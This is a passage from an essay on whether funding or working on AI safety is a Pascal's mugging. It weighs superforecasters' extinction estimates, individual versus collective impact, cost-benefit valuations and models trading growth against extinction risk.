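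Her starting point matters more than her distrust. If she had begun at one in a trillion and been just as sure of it, an estimate that is typically off by a factor of 100 would raise her average only to about 1 in 1.5 billion. A critic can defeat the argument from low estimates this way, but needs a good reason for starting so low with such confidence. Pascal has one, because magic from the Seventh Dimension contradicts almost everything else he knows. The claim that people might build machines they can't control conflicts much less with ordinary experience.

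The superforecasters are also more credible than Pascal's mugger, who wants the wallet and can keep raising his offer until the calculation favours handing it over. Like Baumann, the economist Robin Hanson thought that we should assign a claim a lower probability as its promised payoff grows, and Yudkowsky praises Hanson's argument in *Is Pascal's Mugging the reductio ad absurdum of expected value?* That penalty makes sense for the mugger, because he chooses the payoff to suit his purpose. The superforecasters answered a question about a fixed event, had no obvious interest in a high number, and spent months arguing with people who disagreed with them.

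This reply is limited because FRI paid nothing for accurate forecasts of 2100, and nobody has shown that forecasters can tell a 1 in 260 chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 1 in 26,000 chance. The tournament is a reason to assume a smaller error for the superforecasters than for the mugger, but it doesn't show which row of the table is right.

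## From the size of the risk to the value of acting on it

Safety limits and philosophers' thresholds apply to the probability of a disaster. But someone deciding whether to fund AI safety research, or spend a career on it, needs to know the probability that her action will prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen.

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) uses a story to show that a risk can be large even when a person has almost no chance of reducing it. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone either to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for his victim's wallet. The victim thinks there is one chance in a "bajillion" that the stranger can do it, but the toss will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When the victim complains of a Pascal's mugging, the stranger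 replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50 percent. That reply is no reason to hand over the wallet, and Thornley thinks people make the same mistake when they deny that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging on the grounds that AI catastrophe is likely.

### What a programme could achieve

The probability that an action averts extinction is the product of two others:

P(action averts extinction) = P(extinction without the action) × P(action prevents it, if it was coming).

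The superforecasters estimated only the first factor, the size of the risk. If the true risk is 0.38 percent, no action can reduce it by more than 0.38 percentage points, which limits the good that anyone can do by acting on it.

Suppose a research programme would remove 1 percent of the risk. The chance that it averts extinction by 2100 is

0.0038 × 0.01 = 0.000038, or about 1 in 26,000.

If 10,000 people contribute equally to the programme, each person's share is about 1 in 263 million. Buffon, who ignored probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or less, would ignore the programme. Under Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, the programme counts but one person's share of it does not. Both count under Monton's. A person can therefore accept that a 0.38 percent risk is too large to ignore and still follow a rule under which she ignores her own chance of reducing it.

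Her chance is still 38 million times the one Pascal gave his mugger. A critic would have to claim that she could remove only 1 part in 38 trillion of the risk to bring her chance down to the mugger's. The reward is also much smaller than the mugger's and doesn't depend on quadrillions of imagined people. A 1 in 26,000 chance of averting eight billion deaths is worth about 304,000 lives in expectation, or 30 for each of the 10,000 contributors, which would be a great deal for one career to achieve.

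The 1 percent is an assumption, and the superforecasters' estimate doesn't support it. Thornley thinks an individual's chance is high enough because the future of AI is unsettled and his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But readers who reach powerful people may not change what those people do, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are to succeed.

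### One person's share

Readers of the post replied that people who cite a high risk are usually arguing about what society should do, and assume that a government could do a lot. A commenter in the same discussion agreed that governments could, but said the same assumption about individuals is far too doubtful to leave unstated.

Another reader argued that the charge fails whenever many small actions add up to a large change. If all 10,000 contributors decided that 1 in 263 million was too little to bother with, which looks sensible for one person, the programme would collapse and the 304,000 expected lives would be lost. People make the same mistake when they ignore road deaths because the risk on any one day is tiny.

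This is a good reason to judge a collective project as a whole, but it only helps if the project is worth doing. A million people facing the same mugger can't improve their odds by all paying him, because his magic is real either for everyone or for no one. AI safety researchers might also fail together if their whole approach is mistaken. A 50 percent chance of that would cut the programme's odds from 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 52,000, which is still not small enough to be Pascalian.

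The value of the whole effort also doesn't show that one more person should join it, because early contributors may do the most useful work. Suppose that 10,000 people remove 1 percent of the risk, and that each doubling of their number removes another 0.1 percent of the original risk, so that 20,000 people remove 1.1 percent. The next person to join the first 10,000 would then have about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of averting extinction, roughly a seventh of the average. Again counting only people alive today, that person would save about four lives in expectation, compared with an average of 30.

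Voting is the usual comparison. If 100 million people vote for one of two candidates, and the first candidate's share is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 percent, there are 10 million possible totals. One of them is a tie, so the chance that a single vote decides the election is about 1 in 10 million, which is 26 times the contributor's average chance of averting extinction. If electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens, a vote for that candidate is worth about $3,000 to the country, and few people would call casting it a Pascal's mugging.

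In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion of Thornley's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader rejects the analogy. They argue that democracy works only if most people vote, so a vote helps maintain it even when it doesn't change the result. They also think AI safety compares badly with cancer research, where people make meaningful breakthroughs every year and can tell when they have made one.

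Aviation is a closer parallel. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that a pilot who skipped the pre-flight briefing would probably manage even if an engine failed, so the briefing lowers the chance of a crash by perhaps one in a million or one in a billion. Most people admire pilots who do the briefing anyway. But airlines have decades of evidence that such habits work when everyone keeps them, and AI safety has no comparable record.

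The work might also do harm, which is a worse problem than the size of the chance. Another reader in the forum discussion says that most people in AI safety think some respected projects are making catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. If the programme had a 60 percent chance of removing 1 percent of the risk and a 40 percent chance of adding as much, it would reduce the risk by 0.2 percent on average, and its odds would fall to 1 in 132,000. If the two chances were equal, the programme would be worth nothing, however large the risk.

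### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without counting future generations, justifies far more spending than governments do now on preventing catastrophes. They think the usual argument from the value of the far future goes too far, because it would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

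Their method works like this:

1. They take published estimates for three dangers over the next century, mostly Toby Ord's: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these make a 17 percent chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people.
2. They convert this to a risk per decade, about 1.85 percent.
3. They work out the average American's chance of dying in such a disaster over the next decade. It comes to about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
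4. They value a policy by the deaths it would be expected to prevent, and compare that value with its cost.

Shulman and Thornley say that the estimates needn't be exact, and that the risks often need only exceed some low value. Replacing Ord's 10 percent for AI with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent cuts the risk per decade from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 2,050. A policy against AI risk would still pass a cost-benefit test if its benefits were more than 21 times its costs on Ord's figure.

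Governments price such benefits using the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $118 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

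The table applies it to the superforecasters' extinction estimates, counting about 335 million Americans and eight billion people worldwide. The last two rows discount the benefit by 3 or 7 percent for each year until the deadline, because agencies give less weight to benefits that arrive later.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths worldwide | 8,000 | 2.4 million | 30 million |
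| Expected deaths in the US | 335 | 100,000 | 1.3 million |
| Value to the US of removing the whole risk | $4 billion | $1.2 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Value to the US of removing 1 percent of it | $40 million | $12 billion | $150 billion |
| The same, discounted at 3 percent | $31 million | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| The same, discounted at 7 percent | $23 million | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

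The 2030 figure would justify a modest research grant, and the later ones a large government programme. The 2050 column is the most reliable guide to the interests of people alive today, because the last column also counts extinction at dates by which many of them would have died of something else. Someone who was 30 at the time of the tournament, for example, would be 83 in 2075.

The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the tournament's results. It uses a value of $7 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and projected populations, which include people not yet born. On those assumptions, removing 1 percent of the risk of AI extinction would be worth $20 million to the US government by 2030, $3.4 billion by 2050 and $10.5 billion by 2100.

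For AI catastrophe, the post gives $8.4 billion by 2050 but $5.9 billion by 2100. The longer period can't be worth less, since it includes the shorter one. The value drops because the post treats every death as if it happened at the deadline, when discounting is heaviest, and the same thing happens in the last row of the table above. The post acknowledges that this assumption makes its values too low.

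Spread over 28 years, the $8.4 billion comes to about $300 million a year. The post compares this with Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. That estimate is now old, and nobody knows how much the spending reduced the risk. The post concludes that even low forecasts justify high spending if sufficiently cost-effective ways to reduce the risk exist, and says they probably do.

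Passing a government's test is also much easier than being the best use of a donation. One reader of the post pointed out that good charities can save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, saving the 304,000 lives in the example would cost about $1.5 billion. If the programme cost $1 billion, the sum that Greaves and MacAskill thought would remove at least 1 percent of the risk, it would save lives for about $3,300 each, somewhat less than the charities. If it cost $100 billion, it would still pass the American test before discounting, but giving the same money to those charities would save about 66 times as many people.

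### Accepting risk for faster growth

These calculations include only the money spent on safety. Slowing AI down could also delay its benefits, a trade-off the economist Charles Jones has modelled. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jones (2024) treats advanced AI as a single gamble between much faster growth and extinction. The acceptable risk depends largely on whether extra consumption keeps making people better off. If wellbeing has no upper limit, enough growth can compensate for a substantial chance of extinction. If there is a limit, people who are already rich would gain little from more growth and could lose a great deal.

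Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases, which makes the gamble more attractive because the AI could save lives as well as end them. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live and AI would raise that to 80 if it didn't kill her. If she cared only about her expected years of life, she would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the question to an imaginary planner acting for all humanity. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, it grows by 30 percent a year, but there is a probability *p* that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. If *W*₀ is total welfare in the slow-growing future and *W*₁ is total welfare in the fast-growing one, the planner is indifferent when

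(1 − *p*) × *W*₁ = *W*₀, so the highest tolerable risk is *p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

The answer varies enormously with risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. These are their results with a 3 percent discount rate:

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0012% |

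Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. Their limit of 0.28 percent looks close to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but it is the risk given that AI takes over, whereas the superforecasters' figure includes futures in which it never does. To represent the superforecasters, Growiec and Prettner invented a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes". It has a 20 percent chance of transformative AI and then a 10 percent chance of takeover. After a takeover, there is a 10 percent chance of immediate doom and, failing that, a 10 percent chance that the AI goes wrong later:

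0.2 × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0038.

Takeover has a 2 percent probability in this scenario, but the chance of doom after one is 19 percent, far more than the planner would tolerate. The superforecasters never gave these four numbers, and others would fit 0.38 percent equally well. But if AI can cause extinction only by taking over, the risk given a takeover can't be lower than the overall risk. A planner with a limit of 0.28 percent would therefore refuse the gamble on any version of the superforecasters' estimate in which extinction is immediate. If the overall estimate were 0.12 percent, the planner might accept, because the risk given a takeover would be below the limit if takeover were more than 43 percent likely.

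The limit on tolerable risk depends heavily on how good life is assumed to be already. The published results imply that the model starts people at about 47,000 times the level of consumption at which life would have no value. With a risk aversion of 1.5, they already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible wellbeing, so even enormous growth can add almost nothing. If they instead start at 100 times the zero-value level, they have 90 percent of the maximum, and the tolerable risk rises to about 6 percent.

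Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI safe. With a risk aversion of 1 and the chances of doom from "Nothing Ever Changes", the planner would give up 94 percent of consumption every year, forever. Even after this sacrifice, consumption growing at 30 percent a year would return to its original level in a little over nine years. The calculation also assumes that AI will take over. Applying the same formula to a 0.38 percent chance of immediate extinction gives 7.6 percent of consumption a year.

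They conclude that humanity is drastically underinvesting in AI safety. Their calculation gives the value of removing the risk completely, but doesn't estimate how much risk a given sum would remove. Even a planner willing to pay 7.6 percent of consumption for complete safety should pay nothing for research that won't reduce the risk.

When an action has large benefits as well as dangers, using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' can reverse the conclusion about whether to take it. Clancy found this in the 2024 version of his study of science funding, which concerns engineered pandemics, not AI. He asks whether faster science would do more harm than good by enabling terrorists to design viruses sooner. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

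If there were no danger to civilisation itself, the new threats would have to kill roughly 0.15 percent of the population every year to outweigh the benefits of faster science, and the tournament's forecasts are well below that. The result changes when the risk of extinction is included. By Clancy's calculation, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that faster science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If that break-even point rises in proportion as the risk falls, it would be around 14,000 years on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view, and therefore favours faster science, though tentatively.

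The choice of group matters little for deciding whether a risk is too small to consider, but much more for deciding whether to give up something valuable to reduce it.

### Adding future generations

Counting people not yet born can make the same reduction in risk look thousands of times more valuable. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the largest of these estimates of value come from bad arithmetic, even if it is good to create more happy lives.

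One mistake is to assume that surviving until 2100 secures everything afterwards. This ignores cumulative risk, the chance that a disaster happens at some point over a very long time. Nick Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million of them. But those lives are spread over a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about 2 in a million in every century, and people alive today can't arrange that. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent covers only 78 years, so the present generation can at least affect that risk.

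The other dangers that humanity will face also matter, because someone saved from AI this century may have descendants who die in a pandemic in the next. If the risk is the same in every century and an action reduces it only in this one, Thorstad's model gives

lives gained = lives per century × cut in this century's risk ÷ total risk per century.

The next table uses his model and others he discusses to value the programme from the earlier example, which cuts extinction risk by 0.0038 percentage points. The last three rows assume that ten billion people live in each century for up to a million years.

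| Who counts | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| The eight billion people alive now | 304,000 |
| 30 billion future people, if birth rates stay low | 1.1 million |
| Later generations, with a 20% extinction risk per century | 1.9 million |
| Later generations, with a 1% risk per century | 38 million |
| Later generations, with no further risk | 3.8 billion |

The 30 billion comes from the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that births will fall steadily for centuries. If they are right, or if every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, counting future people makes the programme only about four to six times as valuable as it is for people alive today. There is still a case for acting, but without most of the astronomical value.

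The table also shows what Thorstad calls a dialectical flip. People who want to protect the far future usually argue that the risks are high, but high risks in later centuries make that future shorter and less valuable to protect. The programme is worth 20 times as much if the total risk is 1 percent, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100, as it is if the total is 20 percent. If the programme's effect on AI risk stays fixed, the superforecasters' optimism about other risks strengthens the case for it. If AI risk and all other risks rose in the same proportion, a 1 percent cut in AI risk would be worth the same as before, because only AI's share of the total would matter.

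Many people who think the present is very dangerous avoid this problem by expecting the danger to pass, for example once humanity has learned to control its technology. Ord holds a view of this kind, known as the Time of Perils hypothesis. Thorstad considers it a striking claim and thinks the argument depends on it much more than its supporters usually admit.

His corrections can change a practical decision. An earlier study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved, on the most favourable of their three models. Thorstad gets $250 to $1,000 when he assumes that total risk is 20 percent per century and that the programme reduces only this century's risk. The best global health programmes save a year of life for less, at about $100.

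### How the tournament's participants would spend money

In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked both groups to divide money or researchers among the dangers. They gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of a hypothetical $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

The superforecasters prioritized AI risk even though they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They may have cared more about extinction, which they thought AI was more likely to cause, or have thought, as Hadshar suggests, that work on AI risk was underfunded. The $50 billion question supports Hadshar's explanation, since AI's share of the money was smallest when FRI asked participants to imagine that nobody had spent anything.

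These answers are the closest the tournament came to asking whether action would help, and they suggest that people with low estimates did not think work on AI was futile. But FRI fixed each budget in advance and reserved it for reducing catastrophic risks, so the superforecasters never had to say whether they would take the money from hospitals or schools.
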